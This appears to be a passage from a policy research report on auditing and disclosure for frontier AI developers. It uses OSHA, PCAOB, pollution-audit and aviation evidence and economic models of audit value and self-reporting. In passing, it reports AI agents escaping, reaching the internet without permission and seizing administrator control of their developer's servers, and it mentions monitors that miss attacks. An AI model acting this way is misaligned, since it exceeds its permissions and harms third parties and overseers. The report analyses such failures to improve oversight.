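| Up to 10 km | 39,871 | 0.84 | 36% |
| Up to 25 km | 175,524 | 0.81 | 37% |
| Up to 50 km | 390,329 | 0.66 | 30% |

The 73% figure is much less certain than it looks. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and the top of that range is more violations than the average neighbour had. Johnson also calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His 2017 draft gave a deliberately conservative figure of at least 40, so the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. The evidence that press releases improved compliance nearby is much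 stronger than the evidence for any exact number of inspections equivalent to one release.

OSHA finds violations only where it inspects, and many inspections follow accidents or complaints. A press release might change which workplaces have these, and so which ones OSHA inspects. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Penalties fell by about the same amount, though the estimate was less precise.

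The improvement was about as large in the third year as in the first six months. Neighbouring workplaces also reduced kinds of violation that OSHA had not found at the original workplace, which suggests they were doing more than fixing the problems reported in the news story.

Johnson thinks employers mainly feared how their own workers would react. Within 10 kilometres, an OSHA press release led to 1.77 fewer violations in counties where unions were relatively strong, and to no improvement where they were weak. Workers with more bargaining power could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. This evidence is only suggestive, because counties with strong unions differ from others in many ways. Customers can respond too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. Johnson also recalls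 a former OSHA director saying that company lawyers reported their clients feared an OSHA press release more than a fine.

### Public inspection of accounting firms

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal. The board inspects the private firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. It inspects firms annually if they regularly audit more than 100 such companies, and most others at least every three years. Inspectors review parts of selected audits and the firm's quality control systems. The PCAOB warns that an inspection report is not a "balanced report card", because inspectors do not review every audit or try to find every fault.

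The PCAOB publishes Part I of each report, which describes deficiencies in particular audits. In the most serious cases, the firm approved a company's accounts without enough evidence to support its opinion. Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality control, which stay confidential at first. According to PCAOB guidance, the firm then has 12 months to submit evidence that it has fixed the problems. The board publishes the criticisms only if it is not satisfied.

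This gives accounting firms a strong reason to fix problems and some protection while they do. But when a report has no public criticism of quality control, readers cannot tell whether the inspectors found nothing wrong, the firm fixed what they found, or the 12 months are not over. Published criticisms can also be hard to interpret. The PCAOB notes in its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* that publishing a criticism does not mean the firm is worse than its competitors, and does not take account of repairs the firm made after the deadline.

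Research generally finds that inspections have improved audit quality, according to Audit Analytics' *The PCAOB's Effect on Auditor Market Share*. Because quality is hard to observe directly, some studies use a proxy. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) examines how investors responded to companies' earnings announcements. The new oversight reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor, their financial year-end and the order of the first inspections, which let the researchers separate its effect from other changes in the market.

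After the oversight began, investors responded more strongly to earnings news and traded more in response to companies' annual reports. We would expect both changes if investors trusted the numbers more, since a surprising profit figure should move a share price only if people believe it. But the study measures trust rather than accuracy, so the accounts may have become more reliable, or investors may just have been reassured by the existence of an inspector.

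The board's latest results show that its findings can be hard to interpret. In August 2026 it published inspection reports on the Big Four accounting firms: Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calls the firms' improvement astonishing. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they examined in the 2025 inspection cycle, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2022 and 2023. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. Inspectors examined about 64 audits at each firm, so chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement.

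The firms may have improved a great deal, but the inspectors may also have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, had recently replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge findings before publication. The article speculates that some did so successfully, and part of its reasoning is that the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date. The law keeps the process confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the inspectors' draft findings with the published ones.

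### Choosing and checking AI auditors

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors in every third-party market have poor incentives to tell the truth. In every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. So far, frontier AI developers also hire their own auditors. Gujarat's old system shows that certificates, limits on repeat business and the threat of a ban can all fail if nobody checks the auditors' work. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but it provides no equivalent of a backcheck.

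AI auditors, though, would probably file false reports less often than Gujarat's did. METR takes no fees from developers, and its reputation depends on other researchers in a small field who read its work closely. Gujarat's auditors sold cheap reports that the regulator barely looked at. Duflo and colleagues think reputation may keep auditors more honest in markets with only a few firms, but they add that recent American experience shows this is not reliable without oversight.

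Random assignment would be difficult to copy for AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms doing much the same job. There are only a few frontier developers and a few organisations able to assess them, with different specialities. A random draw could send a biosecurity group to examine a training run for signs of deception. Frequent reassignment would also move people who know one developer's secrets to its rivals, which Anthropic and OpenAI fear. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields, where an auditor needs time to get to know a client. A regulator could choose a suitable AI assessor for, say, three years and forbid the developer to dismiss it. This would remove much of the assessor's reason to please the developer, even though the assignment would not be random.

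Backchecks would be valuable in AI but harder to design. The engineering colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet by the same method as the auditor. No comparable method exists for measuring a model's tendency to deceive its developer, and two careful, honest teams might disagree about it. If a regulator paid assessors for agreeing with a second team, they might learn to report whatever answer they expected from that team.

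Records are easier to check. METR and Redwood Research used a random sample of messages to find the gaps in OpenAI's data. A second team could reread a random sample of the transcripts an assessor had reviewed, to see whether the assessor had missed anything obvious. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could have a known fault hidden in a set of test records and count how many assessors found it. This would test how carefully they worked without requiring agreement on what makes a model safe.

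### Whether publicity would change developers' behaviour

More honest reporting may not make a developer safer. The Gujarat plants that cut their pollution were those that could expect severe penalties, and Illinois's fines are small for companies of the size its law covers. Johnson's results suggest that publicity could add to the pressure from fines, especially if employees or customers act on what they learn.

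AI researchers rarely have unions, but good ones are scarce and can easily find work at a rival company, so they might have the kind of bargaining power that seems to have mattered in Johnson's study. Nobody has measured whether they use it this way. At least one disclosure has affected another developer, when OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test logs. That fits Johnson's finding about neighbours, but it is a single case, and Anthropic might have run a similar search later anyway.

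Johnson's study would be very hard to repeat for AI. He could compare workplaces near one named in a press release with similar workplaces that had probably not heard about a violation. Every frontier developer hears about a major incident at a rival within hours, so none can serve as a comparison group. There are also too few developers for an average to mean much.

Another difference is that OSHA's inspectors found the violations themselves, so an employer could not prevent a press release by keeping quiet. AI developers often discover their own failures, and publicity may give them a reason to look less carefully or disclose less. Johnson's study therefore supports government testing and inspection with published results more directly than it supports relying on companies to report their own failures.

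### Publishing faults and giving time to fix them

The PCAOB's treatment of quality control could suit some AI failures. An assessor might tell a developer that its monitoring tools overlook a certain kind of attack, and publish the criticism only if the developer fails to fix the problem in time. This would avoid revealing an unfixed weakness to attackers and still give the developer a reason to act quickly. The PCAOB's twelve-month deadline would be far too long, because a developer can release several new models in a year. Delaying publication would also be wrong for an incident that had already exposed other companies, which may need to protect themselves immediately.

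Someone would have to decide whether a developer's fix was good enough. The PCAOB can judge a firm against established auditing standards, but AI assessors have no agreed equivalent. A developer could respond to a criticism with a new policy or another layer of monitoring, and reasonable experts might disagree about whether this solved the problem.

The dispute over the Big Four is also relevant to any body that inspects AI auditors. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would license auditors through a government official, whose successors might be more lenient. If the official published only a pass rate and it suddenly rose, readers would not know whether the auditors had improved or the official had become more lenient. They could tell more easily if the official also published the reason for dropping each finding, with secrets removed.

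All three bodies of research count things that people broadly agree on how to define. Gujarat had a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particulate matter per cubic metre of gas, and OSHA had written rules that an employer either broke or followed. There is no similar agreement on what OpenAI should count as a loss of control. It would be easier to compare measures of specific events, such as how often agents reach the internet without permission and how long they keep running after someone notices. But these would cover only part of what people mean by safety, and developers might focus on improving them and neglect other measures.

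## Does public disclosure make a private audit worth less?

Suppose a government published how often each developer's agents reached the internet without permission and how long they kept running afterwards. An insurer that had been paying an auditor for this information could cancel the contract and use the government's free figures. If other clients did the same, some auditors would close, and fewer people would be looking for failures the government had not thought to count.

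Public disclosure makes a private audit worth less if it lowers the audit's *value of information*, which is how much the audit improves a decision on average. An audit that could not change an insurer's decision is worth nothing to the insurer, however thorough it is. If public figures already show that a developer is dangerous, the insurer will refuse to cover it with or without an audit. If years of reliable public tests have found nothing wrong, the insurer may offer cover without one.

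A disclosure can also have the opposite effect, as Hugging Face's probably did when it led to an outside investigation.

### Crowding out in economic models

*Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (Ui, 2022) sets out a standard model of the effect. A policymaker, such as a central bank, gives many firms a free estimate of an uncertain quantity. Each firm decides how much to spend on its own research into that quantity and then chooses an action, such as how much to produce. The best action depends on the quantity's true value and on what the other firms do.

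The model measures information by its precision, which is higher when an estimate tends to be closer to the truth. Call the precision of what everyone knew at the start *p*, the precision of the public estimate *y*, and the precision of each firm's own research *x*. When all the firms do the same amount of research, the benefit to a firm of slightly more precise research is

b² / ((1 − a)x + y + p)²

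Here *b* is how strongly the best action depends on the true state, and *a* is how strongly each firm wants to match the others (*a* is always less than one, and is zero if the firm doesn't care what the others do). Because *y* is in the denominator, a better public estimate lowers the benefit of private research. The research still costs the same, so firms do less of it.

As an example with invented numbers, if *b* and *p* are both 1 and each unit of private precision costs 0.01, firms buy research until the benefit of another unit falls to 0.01. This happens when (1 − a)x + y + p reaches 10. If firms ignore one another and the public estimate has a precision of 3, each firm buys 6 units. If the policymaker raises the public precision to 5, each firm buys 4 units, so it is as well informed as before and saves the cost of two units.

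If *a* is 0.5 instead, so that firms want to act alike, the same improvement cuts private research from 12 units to 8, and the total precision of what a firm knows falls from 16 to 14. Such firms put extra weight on the public estimate because they know everyone has seen it, so they cut their own research by more than the public estimate improves. In *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022), Ui assumes a different kind of research cost and reaches the similar result that more public information leaves firms less informed overall if and only if they want to match one another.

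The firms are not always worse off for being less informed, because they also spend less on research. Whether the saving outweighs the loss depends on the model's assumptions. With the research costs in *Impacts of Public Information*, some disclosure is always better than none, but under the assumptions of Ui's other paper, disclosing nothing can be the best policy.

Several assumptions fit AI developers badly. In both models, the public estimate concerns the same quantity that firms are researching and is equally likely to err in either direction. A disclosed AI incident usually concerns one past failure, and the person describing it often has a stake in how it looks. The models also assume that firms can adjust their actions by small amounts, whereas a hospital usually either uses a particular AI model or doesn't.

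### Why public information can encourage research

Cai and Dong (2022), in *Public Disclosure and Private Information Acquisition*, point out that economists have typically found that public disclosure crowds out private research in models where research is a substitute, meaning that one trader's research makes another's less worthwhile. They study a market where research is a complement, meaning that one trader's research makes another's more worthwhile. A working paper on this kind of market, *Public Disclosure, Private Information Acquisition, and Complementarity*, finds that disclosure can lead traders to do more research, especially when they are very uncertain about the state of the economy.

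An audit of one AI developer could make other audits more or less useful. If several insurers had different developers audited by the same method, each audit would make the others more useful, because each insurer could compare its own client with the other developers. But if one insurer paid for an audit of OpenAI and the auditor published the results, a second insurer might decide it didn't need its own audit.

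Demand for private information can also rise and then fall as public information improves. Aoyagi (2024), in *The Crowding-in Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition*, finds this pattern in a model of asset trading. A company that sells information can take advantage of it, which may help explain why free and paid information exist side by side in financial markets. Traders profit by knowing more than other traders, so the result does not apply directly to someone choosing an AI model. But a much simpler example, with one customer and no market, produces the same rise and fall.

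### An invented customer

In a simple example, a customer is deciding whether to rely on a developer and thinks there is a 0.3 probability that its safety practices are bad. Relying on the developer is worth 1 to the customer if the practices are good and −4 if they are bad, while not relying on it is worth 0. Without more information, relying on the developer would be worth 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 on average, so the customer does not rely on it.

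Now suppose an auditor offers the customer an audit that flags 80% of bad developers and mistakenly flags 10% of good ones. The customer will rely on the developer only if it passes. The probability that the developer is good and passes is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The probability that it is bad and passes is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. On average the customer gains 0.63 − 4 × 0.06 = 0.39. Since the customer would get 0 without the audit, the audit is worth 0.39.

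Next, suppose the government exposes half of all bad developers and never accuses a good one. The probability that the developer is bad but unexposed is now 0.15. Relying on any unexposed developer is worth 0.7 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.10, so the customer will rely on one even without an audit. With an audit, the probability of relying on a bad developer falls to 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and the customer gains 0.63 − 4 × 0.03 = 0.51. The audit is worth the difference, 0.41.

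If the government exposes 90% of bad developers, the same steps give 0.58 without the audit and 0.606 with it, so the audit is worth only 0.026.

| Share of bad developers exposed | Customer's average gain without an audit | Gain with an audit | Value of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 41.7% | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.606 | 0.026 |

As disclosure increases, an audit's value rises at first because the government exposes some of the bad developers that the auditor missed, which makes a pass more trustworthy. Without an audit, a customer stays away until the government exposes 41.7% of bad developers, so disclosure below that level is worth nothing on its own.

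When the government exposes 41.7% of bad developers, relying on an unexposed developer is worth exactly 0, so the customer is indifferent and advice is most valuable. Above that rate, the customer would rely on an unexposed developer even without an audit, so the audit helps only by catching bad developers the government hasn't exposed. As the government exposes more of them, the audit catches fewer, but it still wrongly flags one good developer in ten. Once the government exposes about 93%, the customer would do just as well ignoring the auditor.

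More government disclosure never leaves the customer worse off. As disclosure increases, the customer's gain with an audit rises from 0.39 to 0.606, even though the audit itself adds less.

The rise also depends on the customer being wary to begin with. A customer who thinks only 10% of developers are bad will rely on them without more information. For that customer, the audit's value never rises with disclosure. It is 0.23 with no disclosure and 0.07 if the government exposes half of the bad developers. So disclosure should increase demand for audits mainly among people who would otherwise avoid a developer, perhaps including the insurers that now exclude AI harms from their policies.

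### What the calculation leaves out

These numbers are based on the assumption that the government is equally likely to expose bad developers the auditor would have caught and ones the auditor would have missed. If the government exposes half of the bad developers, but only ones the auditor would have caught, the audit is worth 0.29 instead of 0.41. If it starts with the ones the auditor would have missed, the audit is worth 0.53. Government disclosure therefore lowers the audit's value more when it repeats auditors' tests than when it uses evidence they can't see. Hugging Face's disclosure was of the second kind because it came from the company's own server logs, which an auditor working inside OpenAI would not normally see.

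The example also leaves out what happens after the government exposes a developer. The customer will want to know what caused the failure, how far it went and whether the developer has fixed it, and an auditor with access to the developer's records can help answer all three questions. Suppose an exposed developer announces a repair, and the customer thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the repair has failed. If the payoffs and the auditor's accuracy are the same as before, the calculation is also the same, and an audit of the repair is worth 0.39.

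This changes the result considerably at high levels of disclosure. If the government exposes 90% of bad developers, the customer has a 27% chance of dealing with an exposed one. Audits of repairs then add an average value of 0.27 × 0.39 = 0.105, about four times the original audit's remaining value of 0.026. Auditors might keep most of their income but spend their time checking repairs instead of looking for new failures.

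A very alarming disclosure could end this demand too. With these numbers, if the customer thinks the chance that the repair failed is above about 53%, even a pass from the auditor will not make the developer worth relying on. The customer would need a more accurate audit, which would probably require more time and wider access than auditors now get.

Disclosure can also show that an earlier audit missed something. If customers learned that auditors catch only 50% of bad developers rather than 80%, the original audit would be worth 0.03 instead of 0.39. If auditors caught fewer than 47.5%, it would be worth nothing. One missed failure should not change anyone's mind this much, because an auditor who catches 80% of bad developers will still miss one in five. But AI auditors have short records, and a customer may have little else to judge them by.

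### The customer, the developer and everyone else

At present the developer usually decides whether an audit takes place, and its interests can be almost the opposite of the customer's. In the example, without disclosure, the customer will not rely on a good developer that hasn't been audited, but will rely on an audited one 90% of the time, so a good developer wants an audit. Once the government exposes half of bad developers, the customer will rely on any unexposed developer. An audit can then only hurt a good developer, because it carries a 10% chance of losing the customer by mistake. The customer still values the audit at 0.41, slightly more than before, but neither a good developer nor an unexposed bad one wants it.

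Commissioned audits could therefore disappear even though readers still want them. Customers could prevent this by refusing to deal with unaudited developers. Real developers also have other reasons to let auditors in, such as finding faults they can fix. An exposed developer has the strongest reason, because it has already lost the customer and an audit could win the customer back. OpenAI's decision to invite METR and Redwood Research after the July attack fits this pattern.

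Other people may be affected even if they have no dealings with the developer, like the companies whose servers an escaped agent might attack. They are safer if customers avoid bad developers, since a developer with fewer customers has less money and fewer running models. Suppose that the customer has to pay 0.30 for the audit:

- With no disclosure, the audit is worth 0.39, so the customer buys it. There is a 6% chance that the customer ends up relying on a bad developer.
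- If the government exposes half of bad developers, the customer still buys the audit, and the chance falls to 3%.
- If the government exposes 62%, the audit is worth slightly less than 0.30. The customer stops buying it, and the chance jumps to 11.4%.

The customer's average gain, after paying for any audit, rises at each step, from 0.09 to 0.21 to 0.24. But once the customer stops buying audits, outsiders face more risk than they did with no disclosure, and this remains true until the government exposes more than 80% of bad developers. An audit required by law, like the one Illinois plans from 2028, would avoid this because it does not depend on what customers will pay.

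The same reasoning suggests that customers will buy too few audits even without disclosure. If an auditor publishes its results, a hundred customers may benefit from an audit that only one of them paid for, and each would prefer that another customer pay.

### Accurate reporting and the regulator's reason to check

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed share of bad developers. But developers may behave differently when they expect to be exposed, and the people who check on them may change their behaviour too. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which people tend to copy behaviour that has worked well for others. The model has four groups: developers, users, regulators and commentators (journalists and other opinion leaders). Developers can build safe or unsafe AI, and regulators can choose whether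 to check on them properly. Commentators can pay to investigate, or they can guess and sometimes mislead their readers. Users can follow the commentators' advice or avoid AI altogether.

In one version, commentators investigate the developers. What a regulator gains by checking is then the product of five things, minus the cost of the checks:

- the share of commentators who do not investigate
- the share of users who follow commentators' advice
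- the share of developers who build unsafe AI
- the chance that a commentator who guesses is wrong
- the regulator's reward for catching an unsafe developer, minus the cost of punishing it

If every commentator investigates, the first of these is zero, so multiplying them gives zero and the regulator only loses the cost of checking. In this model, regulators earn a reward only for catching a developer whose product people use, and users have already avoided the unsafe products. The developers behave safely anyway, because users would abandon them if they didn't. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that accurate reporting can act as a "soft" form of regulation and make formal regulation largely unnecessary.

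This is crowding out, but the model may exaggerate it. In one of the main simulations, the regulator gains 1 for catching an unsafe developer, loses nothing by punishing and loses 0.5 by checking. If it guesses instead of checking, it is wrong half the time. Even if every developer is unsafe and no commentator investigates, checking gains the regulator only 0.5 more than guessing, which the 0.5 loss cancels out. Regulators therefore have almost no reason to check even without accurate reporting, so it cannot take much away.

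The result also depends on harm reaching people only through products they choose to use. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers, so users could not have protected Hugging Face by avoiding the model, however good the reporting was.

In the other version, commentators investigate the regulators. Users adopt AI only if they hear that the regulator is doing its job, and the regulator benefits from adoption, for instance through taxes on sales. If reporting is accurate and developers are safe, a regulator that checks properly gets this benefit minus the cost of checking, while one that doesn't gets nothing, so accurate reporting now gives regulators a strong reason to check. Safe development, effective regulation and user trust can then last under a wide range of conditions, though not when regulation is very expensive and even unsafe AI is slightly useful.

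These two versions suggest that publishing developers' failures and publishing the failures of those who check on them can have opposite effects, but the support for this is mixed. Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles. The simulated regulators rarely checked on developers in either version, which matches the theory when commentators investigate developers but not when they investigate regulators.

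A September 2025 follow-up, *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues), removes the regulator. Users can pay for a source that is usually right, follow a free one that guesses at random, adopt every product or adopt none.

When this works, it produces a cycle. Users start paying for good information, and developers respond by making safe products. Once most products are safe, users see little reason to pay for information and begin to trust every developer. Some developers then cut corners, users get hurt, and good information becomes worth paying for again. The invented customer would behave similarly. If disclosure deterred enough developers to cut the share with bad practices from 30% to 10%, the audit's value would drop from 0.39 to 0.23. That drop would be a sign that disclosure had worked, but it could also leave too few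 auditors to notice when standards slipped.

The cycle does not always start. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixtures of behaviour, and in 38.6% of them the developers all ended up unsafe and the users stopped adopting AI. Small differences in the starting mixture can matter; in one pair of simulations, cycles continued when half of the developers were safe at the start, but cooperation collapsed when 45% were. The researchers note that their model covers only harm to a product's own users, and that each user listens to a single source, with no allowance for bias.

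### Paying auditors unless they miss something

The regulators in Balabanova and colleagues' model earn a bounty when they catch an unsafe developer. *Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that paying auditors this way can fail. In its model, a government wants good auditors but cannot tell them from bad ones. Good auditing costs more, so in the main example a good auditor loses 1 on each developer before any government payment, while a bad one breaks even. A good auditor catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, and a bad one never does. Developers know which kind of auditor they have before they decide how safe to be.

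Suppose a good auditor deters developers from unsafe behaviour, and the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe developer an auditor catches. A good auditor's clients all behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses 1. A bad auditor's clients are unsafe, but it doesn't notice, so it gets 0. Auditors learn that they do better by being bad. A larger bounty doesn't help, because good auditors still have nobody to catch.

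Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every auditor 1.2 and takes the money back from any later found to have missed a client's unsafe behaviour. A good auditor now ends up with 0.2, because its clients behave safely and it keeps the payment, while a bad auditor loses the payment and ends up with 0. The government is in effect paying auditors for the bad behaviour they prevent, which nobody can count directly.

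The scheme works only if someone else discovers what the auditor missed. The example above assumes that the government always does. If it discovers only half of the missed failures, a bad auditor keeps its payment half the time and averages 0.6, three times as much as a good one. With a payment of 1.2, good auditing is more profitable only if the government discovers more than five-sixths of the failures that auditors miss. A larger payment can make up for weaker monitoring, but it must be more than 2 if the government discovers half of the missed failures, and more than 10 if the government discovers a tenth.

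The government also can't rely on auditors for this information, because a bad auditor will not report its own mistakes. It needs another source, such as its own tests of AI models, incident reports, complaints from victims, or inspectors who repeat part of an auditor's work, as public inspectors of accounting firms do. Bova and colleagues conclude that auditing and government regulation are complements, and that the government must be able to monitor developers independently.

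Under such a scheme, better disclosure would make good auditing more profitable rather than crowd it out. Confidential reports could have the same effect, because it would come from the government knowing about failures. If customers also choose between auditors, publication would add to the effect by letting them avoid one that had missed an obvious problem.

The scheme has weaknesses even in theory. A good auditor still misses 40% of unsafe developers. If developers behave unsafely no matter who audits them, a good auditor will often lose its payment too, and will end up worse off than a bad one that spent nothing. Bova and colleagues also found that the scheme works less well with 10 AI companies than with 50, and there are fewer than 10 leading frontier developers. To treat auditors fairly, the government would have to distinguish failures that a competent auditor should have found from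 those that nobody could have found, and there are no agreed standards for doing so.

No law discussed so far pays auditors like this. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act comes closest, since verifiers that approve unsafe models could lose their licences.

Paolo Bova and The Anh Han worked on all three of these governance models, so the models do not independently confirm one another. But they help explain why disclosure can have opposite effects on the people who check developers. Disclosure takes away some of their income if they earn money only by finding failures first, but it gives them a reason to look harder if they lose money when someone else finds a failure they missed.

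### Evidence from real developers

These results all come from equations and simulations, and none measures whether insurers, customers or developers bought more or fewer AI audits after a disclosure. Balabanova and colleagues (2025) used a model partly because, they wrote, there was still too little data to compare ways of regulating AI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explains that how evaluators, developers and customers affect one another is hard to study empirically, because it depends on what would have happened under different rules. The paper presents its simulation, which compares public tests of AI models with tests whose contents stay secret, as a way to generate hypotheses rather than as a prediction.

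The events of 2026 also do not show whether public disclosure makes a private audit worth less. OpenAI and Anthropic both let assessors in after the Hugging Face disclosure, but their chief executives' promises, official investigations and new laws could also have led them to do so. The assessors also worked mostly at the developers' invitation, so the contracts show what developers were willing to accept but little about what an insurer or a hospital would pay for an audit.

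To measure the effect directly, researchers would need records of how many audits people requested, and what they offered to pay, before and after a disclosure. Insurers and large customers could supply some of these records. Researchers would also need a comparison group that had not heard the news, so disclosures less widely reported than the July attack might be more useful. If a government published test results for some models and kept equivalent results for others confidential, researchers could compare how many customers then asked each developer for an audit.

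## What a developer gains and loses by reporting a failure

Customers, auditors and governments can respond only to failures they hear about, and sometimes only the developer knows about one. If a developer discovers that one of its agents broke into another company's system, reporting it may bring a fine, a lawsuit, lost customers or an investigation. Staying silent avoids all of this unless somebody finds out, in which case the developer faces consequences for the cover-up as well as the failure.

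A developer that considers only its own interests reports a failure if *R* is less than *q* × *C*, where *R* is the loss from reporting, *q* is the chance that someone else exposes the failure, and *C* is the loss from exposure after concealment.

As an invented example, let *R* be 30, *q* be 0.2 and *C* be 100. The developer loses 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average by concealing the failure, which is less than the 30 it loses by reporting, so it stays silent. If victims and researchers get better at tracing agents and *q* rises to 0.4, the average loss from concealment rises to 40 and the developer reports. It would also report if *q* stayed at 0.2 and *R* fell to 15.

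*R* includes much more than fines. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that a developer may attract scrutiny by revealing that its models work with little human oversight. Publishing only a summary limits the damage to its reputation, but a regulator who gets the details may still object. The paper also gives reasons *R* may be lower than managers fear. A developer that finds a bad practice early can fix it before it causes a serious incident, and some developers want to be seen as the best in the industry.

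### Whether to look for failures

A developer decides how hard to look for failures before it decides whether to report them. Suppose the law requires it to report any failure it knows about, and it loses 30 by reporting. A failure it doesn't know about has a 0.2 chance of coming to light, in which case the developer loses 60, less than the 100 above because there was no cover-up. If a failure exists, the developer loses 0.2 × 60 = 12 on average by not looking, and 30 by finding and reporting it. It is therefore better off not looking, even if looking is free.

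Reducing the loss from reporting may not be enough to change this. If *R* is 15, the developer will report a failure it already knows about, because it would lose 20 by concealing it. But in this example, it won't look for failures until *R* falls below 12.

The example leaves out a developer's main private reason to look for faults, which is that an undiscovered one can hurt the developer too. For instance, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of some of the company's own servers. Developers monitor their models, but may monitor less than outsiders would want because they don't bear all the harm.

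A legal duty to monitor addresses this by penalizing inadequate monitoring. With these numbers, the penalty would have to add more than 18 to the average cost of not looking. A duty to keep records supports the duty to monitor, since an investigator needs logs to work out what happened and what the developer knew.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models how disclosure rules affect whether firms pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm earns 100 if customers know its product is safe, 20 if they know it is risky, and 50 if nobody knows, and that the product is equally likely to be safe or risky. If the firm must publish whatever it learns, testing brings in an average of (100 + 20) ÷ 2 = 60, only 10 more than not testing.

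If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that gets bad news can keep quiet. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of silent firms, because a silent firm may not have tested. If a silent firm earns 40, testing brings in (100 + 40) ÷ 2 = 70 on average, which is 30 more than the firm would earn without testing. A test that costs 20 is therefore worth buying if disclosure is voluntary but not if it is compulsory.

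Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure makes better use of what firms know, but voluntary disclosure leads them to learn more. This also holds if firms are liable only for harm they cause through carelessness. If they must pay for all harm they cause, however careful they were, customers no longer need to know the risk, so the two rules have the same effect.

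The case for voluntary disclosure is weaker for AI incidents. In the model, voluntary disclosure helps because customers hear more good news, but a company whose servers an agent might attack needs to hear the bad news, and may not be a customer at all. Polinsky and Shavell also say that compulsory disclosure would be clearly better if the government could perfectly regulate how much firms test. Real testing rules are far from perfect. American bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. A rule for AI might similarly require developers to monitor their agents' internet traffic but not a message board on an internal server.

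### Lower penalties for those who report

Governments are often more lenient with people who report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how a government can do this without encouraging more violations.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms break a rule. An inspector examines a random 20% of the firms and fines each violator she finds 100, so a violator expects to pay 20. Now she offers a fine of 20 to any firm that confesses before she examines it. Confessing costs a violator no more on average than staying silent, and Kaplow and Shavell assume that all the violators then confess. The inspector examines 20% of the remaining 900 firms, or 180 instead of 200. Breaking the rule still costs 20 on average, so no more firms break it than before.

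The offer also helps firms that dislike risk, because they pay a fixed 20 instead of gambling on paying 0 or 100. But it works only if the inspector still examines firms that don't confess and heavily fines any violators among them. If she lowered the fine for confessing to 5, violators would still confess, but more firms would break the rule because they would pay only 5 for doing so.

The model assumes that violators know what they have done and that an examination always reveals the truth, but either assumption could be wrong for AI developers. The government also controls only part of what a developer loses by reporting. If a developer would lose 25 in customers and private lawsuits by reporting, and an average of 20 by concealing, it does better to conceal even if the fine for reporting is zero. To change that, the government would have to make exposure more likely, punish concealment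 more heavily, or keep the report confidential.

### Evidence from polluters and pilots

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower penalties for self-reporting since 1995. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. Since 2000, companies have had 21 days to report. The EPA can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule, and it refuses the discount for violations that are repeated or caused serious harm.

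*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies reported under the policy were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself, and many concerned paperwork. The simple model predicts this if reporting a serious violation hurts a company much more than reporting a minor one, and the serious violation is not much more likely to come to light. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. This supports Kaplow and Shavell's view that leniency needs a credible threat behind it. Neither study could count the violations that nobody reported or found.

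American aviation relies more on confidentiality. In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was meant to fill this gap. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days. Accidents and crimes get no such protection. The system has received more than a million reports, so people trust it enough to use it. But NASA warns that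 the number of reports on a problem doesn't show how often it occurs, and the total doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented.

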